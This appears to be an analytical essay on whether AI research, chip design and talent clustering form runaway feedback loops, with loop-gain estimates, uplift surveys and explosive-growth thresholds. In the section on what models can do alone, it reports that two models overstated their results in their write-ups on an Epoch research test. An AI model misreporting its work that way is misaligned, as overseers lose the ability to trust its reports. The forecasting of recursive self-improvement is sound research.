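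Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published findings on 6 November and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it reported that the model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

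The public wording changed from "not yet" to "met" in three months, although the private estimate had started at just under two. With an error range as wide as METR's, the company could have defended either answer for most of that time. The threshold concerns the pace of progress, not the loop gain, so meeting it does not mean the loop will run away.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

Anthropic may simply have adopted a better training method later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not good enough then. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both speedups.

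The public index gives this argument some support. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that the slope did not change again when Anthropic accelerated. But the index leaves out unreleased models. It also tracks whichever company is ahead, so Anthropic could have accelerated for some time while catching up without changing the top score.

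METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 is consistent with the explanation that a new training method could have started the acceleration. But a new method should make the line steeper only once, whereas AI assistance should keep making it steeper as the models improve. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. An increase would be expected from AI feedback, but this one is small compared with the uncertainty.

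Part of the rise may be a one-time jump. Early in 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, previously its largest. METR concluded that a jump alone could not account for the data, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well. A jump is hard to reconcile with METR's finding on compute, unless Mythos was on the usual compute trend and the Opus models released around the same time were below that trend.

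Hiring may also explain some of the acceleration. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it probably the biggest factor. New staff would increase research effort without any feedback from AI. If Anthropic published its number of capability researchers each quarter, outsiders could estimate how much hiring contributed.

### Code volume, working speed and research speed

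Anthropic's best-known figures on AI assistance measure how much code its engineers add. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as many lines per engineer per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to the company's share prospectus, the figure had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code in September. The baselines differ slightly, but code per engineer rose roughly fivefold in one quarter. METR's findings do not suggest that research sped up by nearly that much.

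Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it takes 40 per cent of the week and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 of a week, so the researcher is 1.54 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only 1.67 times as fast. Faster coding also changes which experiments people run. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. The extra experiments are useful, but probably less so on average than the ones people chose when each took a day or two to set up.

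Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold figure is still quite informative. If the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, the uplift from coding agents alone is more than twofold in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and if it did so here, the calculation would overstate the uplift by counting the extra length as extra research.

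Working speed also differs from the speed at which models improve. Cotra starts from the doubled pace of progress and works backwards to how fast the researchers must be working. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

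The rounded figures used for the revenue loop give a similar answer. In that calculation, a gain of 15 index points a year corresponded to a tenfold rise in effective compute, 3.3-fold from chips and threefold from algorithms. If each point still represents the same percentage increase in effective compute, 29 points a year correspond to an 87-fold rise. With 3.3-fold still coming from chips, the remaining 26-fold comes from algorithms, which are then improving 2.9 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

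Developing new algorithms also requires experiments. If researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the pace with labour alone takes nine times as much labour. The table applies this to METR's range, assuming that AI causes all the acceleration and that compute keeps growing at its old rate.

| Acceleration on the index | Acceleration in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
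|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 2.9 | 4.9 | 24 |

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now need an uplift of about 10. Staff reported a similar figure in informal polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. The agreement is weak evidence for either number, because METR's range for the acceleration is wide enough that a poll result of 3 or 20 would have fitted almost as well.

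### How far to trust self-reports

Staff answered the October polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Earlier surveys are only slightly stronger evidence. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a forum post by wunan. The fourfold figure used to estimate the loop gain came with the Mythos Preview model in 2026.

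Part of the trouble is that the question can be read in different ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one natural reading of the fourfold figure, that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could work four times as fast, at meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls an uplift of that size very unlikely. An engineer who answers "four" may instead be thinking of the tasks given to Claude that week, many of which nobody would have done by hand.

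METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

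METR's doubts about self-reports come partly from its own randomised trial. In 2025 it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools on projects the developers knew very well, so it is a poor guide to productivity today, but it is much better evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up.

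The 2026 follow-up trial, which gave the speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier, had a different problem. Developers withheld tasks they were unwilling to do without AI (METR, 2026). One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of someone's work and speeds up the rest by a tenth. If developers submit only the second half to the trial, the measured speed-up is 1.1, while the true figure for all the work is 1.4. As AI becomes more useful, this bias grows and randomised trials become harder to run, even though their results matter more.

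METR hopes that more developers will follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments. A company could also randomly assign whole teams to different models for a month, then compare their research results. That would measure uplift to research directly, but it would slow down some of the teams.

### What models can do on their own

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The task is well specified and automatically scored, like the work on which METR measured the acceleration.

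In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one. The test covered only one method, which is a small sample, but a model that can make existing code 52 times as fast and can't find a new training method will speed up routine research and leave people as the bottleneck for the rest.

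Benchmarks may also overstate how much models can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's task lengths with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, some of the doubling on Anthropic's index may not reflect better research ability. However, Naam's data come from other companies, and METR's judgement about Anthropic used internal evidence that Naam could not see.

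Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also depends on how the company divides research into tasks, because a quarter of the tasks could contain far less than a quarter of the difficulty. METR's interviews support a more modest view, that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR of early signs that this could change soon.

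### The loop gain recomputed

The previous estimate of the loop gain, 0.56, came from spreading a fourfold uplift over all the progress since early 2025. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that most of the uplift came late, when it rose from about 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. That is a 3.2-fold increase, and the natural logarithm of 3.2 is 1.16.

If the index rises 15 points a year, it gains 8.75 points in seven months, and each point raises the logarithm of uplift by 1.16 / 8.75 = 0.133. The loop gain is this figure times 6.5 (the number of index points per unit of log compute) times a return to research of 1, or 0.86. If the index rises 29 points a year, it gains 16.9 points in the same seven months, each point adds 0.069, and the loop gain is 0.45.

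Faster progress implies a weaker loop because the survey fixes the total rise in uplift. If the models improved more over those seven months, each unit of improvement did less to speed up research.

The table adds two variations. One treats staff as a third of research effort, as in the earlier estimate. The other uses the rise over about six months from fourfold in spring 2026 to twelvefold in the October polls.

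| Rise in reported uplift | Gain at 15 points a year | Gain at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold to fourfold | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| The same, with staff a third of effort | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Fourfold to twelvefold | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Every value is below 1, but the values vary too widely to be very reassuring, and the choice of index rate alone changes the result by almost a factor of two. The two rates are also hard to compare because the 6.5 comes from Epoch's public index and the 29 from Anthropic's private one. If 29 points on Anthropic's index represent the same improvement as 15 on Epoch's, the 6.5 has to be scaled up by the same ratio, which brings the gain back to 0.86.

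Anthropic's index may not be comparable to Epoch's. Taken at face value, its rise of 29 points a year implies that algorithms are improving 26-fold a year, while the highest published estimate is tenfold. Either Anthropic's algorithms are improving faster than anyone outside the company has measured, or its index rises more per unit of compute than Epoch's does.

The return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, must also be recalculated if efficiency grows 26-fold a year. The surveys imply that AI's uplift to research multiplies by 3.2 in seven months, or by about 7 in a year. Combined with threefold growth in staff and chips, this makes effort grow about 22-fold a year, so the return is still about 1 and the loop gain is just under 0.5. If effort were assumed to grow only threefold, as before, the return would be about 3 and the loop gain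 about 1.3, which would appear to be a runaway. But that calculation uses the surveys to measure how much AI adds to research while ignoring what they imply about effort.

Anthropic could settle the question of scale by checking how fast scores on its index rise with training compute. Measuring uplift would still be the larger problem, because every figure in the table depends on employees' guesses about how fast they work.

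## Chip design and production, and how the loops add up

When AI improves a chip, engineers can measure the change in its area and power use instead of relying on people's reports of their own productivity. Hardware contains two feedback loops, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls chip technology and chip production. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Each new chip can then do more computing, which is used to train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, and eventually do everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

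The documented cases nearly all concern chip design, which is only one part of chip technology.

### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaChip does floorplanning, the step that fixes where each block of a circuit goes. It places one component at a time on a blank grid and is rewarded for the quality of the finished layout. Before starting on a new chip, it trains on blocks from earlier ones. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip produces in hours a layout that would take people weeks or months. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every generation of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), since 2020.

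TPUs in turn train and run Google's Gemini models, but AlphaChip is a separate, much more specialised system that doesn't use Gemini, so a better Gemini doesn't improve the next chip layout. AlphaChip does improve with practice, but only as fast as Google gives it new chips to work on.

In AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, Gemini does supply the ideas. It proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one of Gemini's basic calculations 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The system also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide, and identified unnecessary bits in a circuit that multiplies matrices. Google checked that the circuit still worked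 without them and put the change into an upcoming TPU.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in TPU design. The system had also found better rules for choosing which data to discard from a cache, a small, fast memory. The search took two days, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

The savings are small compared with ordinary growth. If Google's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as the industry's does, 0.7 per cent more computing power equals about two days of growth. The 1 per cent cut in training time equals about three days of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. Google keeps both savings for as long as it uses the new code, but it can't recover the same idle machines twice.

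A saving creates feedback only if it brings the next one sooner. A single 1 per cent gain permanently raises computing power by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent gain every week would raise computing power by 68 per cent in a year, and there would be feedback if the extra power also sped up the search for further gains. The cut from months to two days is therefore better evidence of a loop than the 0.7 per cent saving, although it applies only to problems that a computer can score automatically.

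### AI in the design of OpenAI's chip

The most detailed case from 2026 is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI (2026) says that it and its partner Broadcom went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, and partly credits its own models. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tested Jalapeño in OpenAI's laboratory, accepts that AI sped up the work, but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so it is unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI.

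OpenAI's models also changed the chip's circuits, as OpenAI described in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026). ifeng's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) gives the figures. The changes shrank the logic in the chip's vector unit by about 13 per cent and in its matrix unit by about 10 per cent. One multiplier became 15 per cent smaller and now finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. If the logic in these two units filled half the chip (an invented share), the changes would free about 6 per cent of its area. Like Google's 0.7 per cent, this is a one-off saving.

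OpenAI then applied the method to AMD's flagship graphics chip, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. The models rewrote the code that describes the circuits, improving a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent on important blocks. OpenAI equates this with about a year of normal design progress, achieved in under five months. That is at least 2.4 times the usual speed, the closest thing to an uplift figure for chip design. It probably overstates the uplift for a whole chip, because 14 per cent was the largest gain and other blocks improved less. The improvements on AMD's next processor were in single digits.

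General-purpose models are still much worse than engineers at floorplanning. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (Nova-Silicon Team, 2026) tested AI agents on a real design in which 99 large blocks had to fit into an L-shaped region, taking up 71 per cent of it. Standard design software then placed the remaining logic and estimated the wiring, and the researchers scored the result from 0 to 100, mainly on signal timing and wiring congestion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 31 over four runs. The team's own specialised system averaged 58 over eight, and an engineer's earlier layout scored 92. The test covered only one design, and the team was evaluating its own system. Still, the large gap between Astra and the engineer suggests that skill at rewriting circuit code doesn't carry over to every step of chip design.

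A startup had AI agents design a new processor architecture called Frostbite. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core that runs instructions in order, and 3.83 times on 15 workloads without AI tuning. These results are from before manufacture, so the finished chip could do worse.

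### How long each loop takes

A better job-scheduling rule can go into use at once, but a new chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed before it can train or run AI models. The table combines Forethought's estimates with the design times above.

| Loop | What has to happen | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, same base model | Fine-tuning or better surrounding software | Days to months |
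| Software, new model | A full training run | About three months |
| Chip technology | Design, then printing a stock of chips | 9 to 24 months for design, plus many months |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |

Jalapeño's nine months cover only part of one turn of the loop. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025 and planned to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026, so nearly two years separate the AI's contribution from the computing power it helped create. In the meantime, OpenAI released far better models than GPT-4o. Those models can help with the next chip, but their contribution will face the same delay.

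Jalapeño also isn't designed for training, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI therefore still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. But the chip could strengthen the research loop, because it runs trained models, including those that do research.

Generation times differ within chip technology too. A factory can often start printing a new design without delay, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until someone builds and installs the new machine. Forethought expects AI to shorten all these delays eventually. It expects companies to automate software research first, because hardware experts often pass on their skills in person, which leaves less data to train on, and because their experiments take place in the physical world.

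### Why weak loops can run away together

Gains in software and hardware multiply. If software becomes twice as efficient and chips twice as powerful, the same number of chips can do four times as much AI work. Small percentage gains approximately add.

Suppose 1 per cent more AI labour makes software 0.6 per cent better. That gain brings another 0.36 per cent, then 0.22, and the whole series adds up to only 2.5 per cent, including the original 1. Suppose the same is true of hardware. Each loop fades on its own. But if AI works on both, 1 per cent more AI labour brings 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 per cent more, which brings another 1.44 per cent, and the gains keep growing.

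Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, turn this into a general condition for growth that is faster than exponential. For each sector, f is the share of research that AI does and β, as in Jones's model, is the rate of diminishing returns. Growth becomes explosive if

f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ + f₃/β₃ > 1

where the three sectors are hardware, software and the rest of the economy. Each term is the loop gain of one sector. The rest of the economy belongs in the sum because better technology there raises output, which pays for more chips and research.

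Each time a technology doubles, the effort needed for the next 1 per cent improvement is multiplied by 2^β.

| Research sector | β | Effort per 1 per cent gain after a doubling | Loop gain if AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 5 |
| Software | About 1 | Twice as much | About 1 |
| Wider economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much | 0.32 |

If AI does only hardware research, the condition is f / 0.2 > 1, where f is the share AI does, so growth becomes explosive once AI does more than 20 per cent of it. If AI does the same share of hardware and software research, the terms add up to 5f + f = 6f, and the threshold falls to 17 per cent. If AI does only software research, it would have to do all of it just to reach the threshold.

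If automation is equal everywhere, the three terms add up to 6.32f, which gives a threshold of 16 per cent. Davidson and colleagues put it at 13 per cent, which requires a sum of about 7.7f. The difference presumably comes from a further economic loop in their model. If AI also does 13 per cent of ordinary production, output rises and can finance more research.

These thresholds are very low because hardware's β is 0.2. That value implies that each doubling of research input has brought five doublings of computing power per dollar, which matches Forethought's reading of the historical record. The 14 per cent improvement to AMD's blocks measures how much better the circuits became, not f, which is the share of all hardware research that AI does, including work on materials and chip-printing machines. A chip company could estimate f from its own records of who did what, but not from area savings.

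### How far to trust the thresholds

The software value comes largely from chess engines. Stockfish's return to research of 0.83 corresponds to a β of 1.2. Chess may be a poor guide to language models, but the 17 per cent threshold hardly depends on the chess estimate. At the bottom of the Stockfish range, a return of 0.53, the threshold rises only to 18 per cent, because hardware accounts for most of the sum.

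The software return matters much more if AI first takes over software research and does little elsewhere. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Without the economic loop, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 1.27, well above the threshold. With a software return of 0.83 the sum would be 1.10, and with 0.53 it would be 0.80, which is too low. AI would then have to do about 9 per cent of hardware research to reach the threshold.

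Doubling hardware's β to 0.4 would raise the threshold for hardware alone to 40 per cent, and for hardware and software together to 29 per cent. Future returns may well be lower than past ones. Forethought starts with a return of 5 for hardware research and reduces it to 3, assuming that thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs and equipment and materials the rest. It then doubles the figure because better chips also allow more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because researchers make the easy discoveries first. It makes a further, unspecified reduction because some experts think current chip technology is near its limits. Forethought still expects a return comfortably above 1, but most of these steps are guesses.

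A more serious problem is that human and AI work may not substitute for each other. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of research and the supply of AI labour grows 1,000-fold. The simple condition treats f as an elasticity, so total research effort rises about fourfold (1,000^0.2). But if researchers must complete every task in turn, and the other 80 per cent of the work still takes people as long as before, research can become at most 1.25 times as fast. More AI labour would then barely speed up research, and the thresholds between 13 and 20 per cent would be of little use for predicting takeoff.

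Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the same example, research can become at most five times as fast when people still do a fifth of the work, ten times when they do a tenth, and twenty times when they do a twentieth. Each halving of the human share doubles the limit, so research can keep accelerating if the halvings come faster and faster. A forecaster who expects strong bottlenecks therefore needs to know how quickly f is rising as well as its current value.

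### Why the condition gives no date

The sum contains no unit of time, so Davidson and colleagues had to calibrate a simulation to recent trends in AI progress to get a date. In the simulation, fully automated software research with 5 per cent automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Those six years start when AI reaches the assumed level of automation, so someone still has to predict when that will happen. Since a minimum generation time rules out a true singularity, the simulation can at best indicate when growth would become very fast, and delays in making chips could push that date back.

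Those delays matter most when no single loop can run away on its own. In the earlier example of two loops with gains of 0.6, if improvements feed back through software after three months and through chips after two years, the flow of improvements grows by about 19 per cent a year. If both loops took three months, it would more than double each year. The total gain is 1.2 in both cases, but in the first the software loop fades unless the chip loop keeps renewing it, so the chip loop's longer delay largely determines the growth rate.

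If software's own gain were above 1, software progress could keep accelerating without more or better chips. Software's gain is therefore worth measuring separately, even if the combined gain is clearly above the threshold, because it helps distinguish a takeoff over months from one over many years.

### Forethought's probabilities for the three loops

Forethought also adds up the loops, but gives rough probabilities that progress would accelerate after AI had taken over all the relevant work. The last column gives its estimates of how much each loop could multiply effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

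| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold, using energy available on Earth |

Chip production gets the highest probability because the argument for it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output at least keeps up with input. If robots also help improve robots, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

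If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2, or 96.5 per cent. Forethought's combined figure is lower partly because the loops could all fail for the same reason. If more computing power stopped making AI more intelligent, both chip loops would weaken. If more intelligence stopped speeding up research, all three would. The probabilities also leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. They also assume that robots can do every job in a chip factory and its supply chain, which is far from true today.

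Acceleration could also start slowly. In a scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress on their own, and acceleration begins only once robots build the factories. Progress is at first roughly as fast as in 2020–2024 because factories take years to build. As construction times shrink, computing power eventually doubles every few months or faster.

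The room for improvement is easier to estimate for chips than for software, because physics sets a minimum on the energy that computing requires. Forethought expects about a hundredfold improvement within current chip technology, and a millionfold in total if chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for ordinary computing operations that erase information. Its estimate for software is based partly on a comparison with how efficiently humans learn, and could be wrong by many powers of ten.

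Which loop drives a takeoff also affects who benefits from it. A software takeoff would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably a company in the United States. If progress also required better chips, that company would need suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would give those countries some influence. If progress required many new factories, Forethought expects an advantage for countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

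## Researchers clustering in a few companies and cities

AI researchers are scarce and work mostly in a few companies and cities. A large laboratory offers colleagues who already know which methods failed, and enough computing power to try an idea at a useful scale. A city with many employers makes it easier to change jobs, raise money or find a specialist. Each researcher who arrives makes moving there slightly more attractive to the next.

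This loop speeds up research only if researchers achieve more together than they would apart. Talented people might simply prefer the same places, which would make a cluster look productive even if it made no one more productive.

### Inventors in large clusters

The best-known estimate comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which follows 109,846 American inventors through their patents from 1971 to 2007. A cluster is the group of inventors working in one field in one city. The ten largest computer science clusters contained 69 per cent of US inventors in that field, and the ten largest semiconductor clusters contained 77 per cent.

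Moretti compared each inventor's patent output at different times, so people who were always prolific couldn't distort the result. The elasticity of output with respect to cluster size was 0.0676, meaning that an inventor produced about 0.7% more patents when their cluster was 10% larger.

Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where the high-tech cluster shrank by 49 per cent between 1996 and 2007 because digital photography ruined the business of its main employer, the film company Kodak. Most of the cluster's inventors had nothing to do with the cause. Those who worked outside both Kodak and photography became 21 per cent less productive relative to inventors in other cities. Those figures imply an elasticity of about 0.34, five times the general estimate. But a city that loses its main employer also loses suppliers, investors and tax revenue, so the size of the cluster was probably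 only part of the cause.

Moretti's general estimate of how cluster size affects inventors' output could have two other explanations. An inventor whose career is already taking off may move to a bigger cluster, so Moretti compared output before and after moves. A local subsidy may both attract inventors and raise their output, so he predicted each cluster's growth from the number of inventors in other cities, which a local subsidy shouldn't affect.

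Wiebe (2026) reports errors in both checks, in a comment accepted by the journal that published the original paper. The check on moves didn't use the change in cluster size from moving, and the effect disappeared when Wiebe used it. In the check on subsidies, the code didn't sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of measuring growth within a city. The corrected estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clusters may still help, because mistakes in the data about who moved could hide a real effect, but the 0.0676 is now only a correlation.

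Wiebe's *Moretti replication published in AER* lists eight smaller problems, which affect the results in different directions. After one correction, larger clusters seem to produce worse patents, as measured by citations. Moretti had found the opposite after adding 0.00001 to each citation count before taking logarithms, which makes going from no citations to one count for 11.5 units and going from one to 100 count for 4.6. Another correction makes the link between cluster size and patenting much stronger in the largest clusters.

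There is better evidence that individual newcomers help. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, studied American patents from 1977 to 2009 and counted the most productive 5 per cent of inventors as top inventors. High earners tend to leave states that tax them heavily, so a tax rise in New Jersey sends some top inventors to California for reasons unrelated to Californian research. Murata and Nakajima used such tax differences to predict arrivals. One extra top inventor raised patenting among people already in the area by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent among those who shared neither an employer nor a patent with the newcomer.

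The average area produced 86 patents a year, so a 6 per cent gain from one newcomer is about five patents. The area around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, averaged 4,300, and the same percentage gain there would be about 260. The percentage effect is therefore probably much smaller in the large clusters that matter most for AI. Taxes may also drive out investors along with inventors, and the investors' money could explain part of the gain.

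### What doubling a cluster would do

If the elasticity of 0.0676 is causal, doubling a cluster's size increases each inventor's patent output by 4.8 per cent (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048), and a tenfold increase in size raises it by 17 per cent.

The loop can run away only if that extra output attracts enough new inventors. Its gain reaches 1 when each 1 per cent rise in output per inventor brings in about 15 per cent more inventors, or about 3 per cent more with Rochester's much higher elasticity. A fashionable city might attract that many for a few years by drawing them from elsewhere, but a whole field can't because training new researchers takes years.

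If a field's ten equal clusters merged into one, its researchers would work 17 per cent faster. At that pace, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would become a 3.6-fold gain, assuming that AI research responds like patenting. This improvement would be useful but could happen only once. Some of this merging has already happened, and estimates of the return to AI research include its effects because they come from years when researchers were already working in clusters.

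### Moves between AI companies

Google lost two of its best-known researchers on consecutive days in June 2026. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer and joint head of Gemini, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, left for Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic a month earlier.

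ifeng's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才* (2026), which relays a Business Insider analysis, explains the moves mainly by shares. Google was already worth more than $4 trillion, which limited how far its shares could rise, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. Anthropic's valuation then nearly doubled between May and its first day of trading in November. The talent loop therefore depends partly on the same investors as the revenue loop, and a fall in AI valuations would weaken both.

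High pay doesn't necessarily keep researchers. Google spent about $2.7 billion on a licensing deal that brought Shazeer back from Character.AI, a start-up Shazeer had co-founded. Shazeer left again after about 20 months, though the deal also paid for other people's work.

In China, DeepSeek has lost researchers to Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance, one of them for a package rumoured to be worth nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million). ifeng's *年薪千万不如估值百亿* (2026) counts ten core researchers marked as departed among the nearly 300 people credited in the report on DeepSeek's V4 model. That is only 3 per cent, but the company has lost leading contributors to its base models and reasoning research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls keeping the team stable the company's biggest risk. DeepSeek still finished V4, so the departures can't have been crippling, at least in the short run. By contrast,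 Axios attributed a delay to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro partly to low morale and lost staff.

Some of the people who leave start new companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left after 27 years and took three leading researchers with him to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering. Google planned to invest in it and sell it computing power. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and by May 2026 investors valued it above OpenAI's latest valuation. Large laboratories thus train researchers, some of whom later compete with them, and this limits how much of the field any one company can hold.

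Cities may keep their advantage even when companies don't, since a researcher can change employers without moving house. In Murata and Nakajima's data, 14 per cent of top inventors' moves ended in the two areas around Santa Clara and San Francisco. The data stop in 2009, before the present AI industry existed, so they are better evidence of the behaviour of long-lived clusters than of where AI research is now.

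### Gains to the field and gains taken from a rival

Suppose two cities have 100 inventors each, and ten of them move from one to the other. With an elasticity of 0.0676, the growing city's output rises by 10.7 per cent and the shrinking city's falls by 10.6 per cent. Total output rises by less than 0.04 per cent, but the growing city now produces 24 per cent more than the other. Talent flows can therefore be good evidence of which city or company will lead, even when they are almost useless for predicting how fast the field will advance.

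Murata and Nakajima estimate that differences in state taxes reduce patenting by up to 65 per cent in some areas and raise it by up to 72 per cent in others. Nearly three-quarters of this effect comes from top inventors moving, and the rest comes directly from the taxes.

A researcher's move can still help the whole field if it spreads knowledge. Suppose four out of five experiments at a laboratory fail, and a newcomer from a rival can recognise half of the failures in advance. The laboratory then needs only 60 experiments to get as many successes as it used to get from 100. The rival loses a researcher but keeps the knowledge. The benefit also reaches people outside the newcomer's company. Based on averages in the patent data, inventors with no link to the newcomer produce about a third of the extra patents.

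The same leak of discoveries between laboratories makes a lead harder to keep. The size of this effect depends on how many months usually pass between a discovery at one laboratory and its first use at another. Companies that hire from each other could estimate this delay from their own records.

### Human colleagues in an age of AI researchers

AI could make it less important for people to work near one another, because copies of a model don't need the months a person may take to learn what colleagues at a new laboratory know. If AI research agents were full substitutes for people, a company with 100 researchers and agents equal to another 10,000 would gain only 0.1 per cent more labour by hiring ten more people, so it would do better to spend the money on chips.

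If people still choose the research questions and judge the results, the same ten researchers add 10 per cent to the scarcest input, and each directs the equivalent of 100 agents. Automation would then make a good researcher more valuable. Recruitment in 2026 fits this case better, since Anthropic was hiring famous researchers while Claude wrote most of its code. But a company might also hire famous researchers to impress investors or to stop a rival from hiring them, so recruitment alone is weak evidence that human judgement is the bottleneck.

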